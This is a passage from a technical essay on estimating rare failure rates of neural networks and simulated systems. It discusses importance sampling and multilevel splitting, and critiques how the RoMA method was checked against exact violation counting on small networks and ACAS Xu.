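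The computation is feasible for a system with simple equations, but the simulator must accurately model events that happen once in a billion hours. If it leaves out a fault that causes a failure once in a million hours, the real failure rate is at least 1,000 times the target, and simulating more hours won't reveal this. A system whose equations are that well known and that quick to simulate is also a good candidate for a formal certificate.

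### Importance sampling and other shortcuts

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by deliberately making failures common and then correcting the estimate to account for this. Suppose a drone fails when a gust exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ if gusts follow a bell curve. An engineer would need about 100 billion ordinary runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value.

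Instead, the engineer can draw gusts from a bell curve centred on six, so that about half the runs fail. Each failure at gust strength z then counts for e^(18−6z), the gust's likelihood in reality divided by its likelihood in the simulation, and each run without a failure counts as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. About 690 runs give the same precision as before, because the variance per run is about 150 million times smaller.

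This case is ideal because the engineer already knew where the failures were. Suppose the drone also fails when gusts from the opposite direction exceed 5.5 standard deviations, which is 19 times as likely as the known failure. The new sampling distribution almost never produces such gusts, so the estimate would be 20 times too low but look just as precise.

If such a gust happened to be sampled, its weight would exceed 10²² and ruin the estimate. Levy and Katz object to importance sampling for neural networks on these grounds, because a few samples with large weights can badly distort the result. A careful engineer would mix several sampling distributions to cover every suspected kind of failure, but this protects against unexpected failures only to the extent that the mixture also covers them.

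Another technique, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For a drone that might hit the ground, the engineer estimates how often it drops below 80 metres, then how often a run that got that low goes on to drop below 70, and so on down to the ground. If each of the nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of hitting the ground is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 9,000 in total, the standard error is very roughly 30 per cent of that probability.

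The engineer has to be able to restart the simulation from the states where each stage ended, and failure has to approach gradually, as it does when a drone loses height. A network that suddenly mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may give no intermediate signs to count. Like importance sampling, the method also relies on the simulator's probabilities for gusts and other disturbances, so any error in those probabilities carries over into the estimate.

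### RoMA against exact counting

RoMA takes a different shortcut by fitting a normal distribution to a network's confidence scores and extrapolating from it to estimate the failure rate. Checking the method requires networks whose true failure rates are known.

Marzari and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates the share of inputs that violate a property. It uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any violation, and then whether it contains any input without a violation. The box is safe if it contains no violations and unsafe if every input in it is a violation. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. The result is the unsafe boxes' share of the total input volume. Calculating this is harder than finding a single counterexample because it amounts to counting all the solutions of a logical formula instead of finding one.

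Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with their own implementation of this algorithm. Exact counting finished on six small artificial networks:

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | RoMA's estimate | Exact counting (s) | RoMA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 | 487 |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 | 458 |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 | 466 |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 | 467 |
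| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 | 486 |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 | 444 |

RoMA's error never exceeded one percentage point. RoMA was slower than exact counting on two of the networks and up to eight times faster on the others.

A further experiment used five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that is a standard benchmark for verifiers. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and recommends the action with the lowest score. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score, and so never rank last, when an intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. RoMA took between 10 and 16 minutes per network and estimated violation rates from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent. Exact counting reached its 24-hour limit on all five networks, so there are no true rates to compare these estimates with.

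Levy and Perl describe the ACAS Xu networks as small enough for exact counting, and present the agreement within 1 per cent as if it applied to those networks. They conclude that statistical verification can provide the accuracy that mission-critical systems require.

For a looser check, RoMA's estimates can be compared with intervals that Marzari and colleagues calculated for the same five networks by a randomised method, with at least 99 per cent confidence. All the estimates fall inside these intervals, but each lies in the lowest fifth of its interval. This could mean that RoMA is too optimistic here, or could simply reflect how the randomised method forms the intervals. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) would allow a stricter comparison, because it gives guaranteed bounds on the violation rate for 36 ACAS Xu networks.

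### Does one percentage point say anything about 10⁻⁹?

Estimating a failure probability to within one percentage point is of little use when failures are rare. A system that fails once in 200 runs and one that fails once in a billion differ by only about half a percentage point, so an estimate this accurate could fail to distinguish them, even though the first fails five million times as often. For rare failures, accuracy should be measured by the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

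Even the exact rates aren't precise enough for this purpose. Marzari and colleagues' counts for the three two-input networks differ from those in the table by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, and 0.22 points is about two million times 10⁻⁹.

The experiment also doesn't test RoMA on failures too rare to count, the only case where its bell curve is useful. None of the six networks fails that rarely. For failure rates between 10 and 95 per cent, an engineer can run 10,000 random inputs and count the failures, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. On networks this small, that takes a fraction of a second.

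In another experiment, Levy and colleagues measured how often a language model kept its verdict on a film review when someone mistyped a letter. The confidence scores failed a normality test, even after the transformation. Yet for two versions of the model, the estimates from a sample of 500 sentences were 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, close to the 94.61 and 93.84 per cent found by an exhaustive check. Close agreement at such rates is therefore no evidence that the normality assumption holds.

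Near 10⁻⁹, RoMA's estimate depends entirely on the fitted normal curve, because that rate corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, where a sample of 1,000 contains no data. Even if the normal shape is exactly right, a standard deviation estimated from 1,000 scores is typically off by about 2 per cent, which changes the reported rate by a factor of about two. If the real distribution has a slightly heavier tail, the error can be many times larger. A more informative experiment would use properties that a network violates for one input in a million, and report the ratio of RoMA's estimate to the exact rate. Such an experiment may well be feasible, since exact counting finished within 15 minutes on each of the two-input networks.
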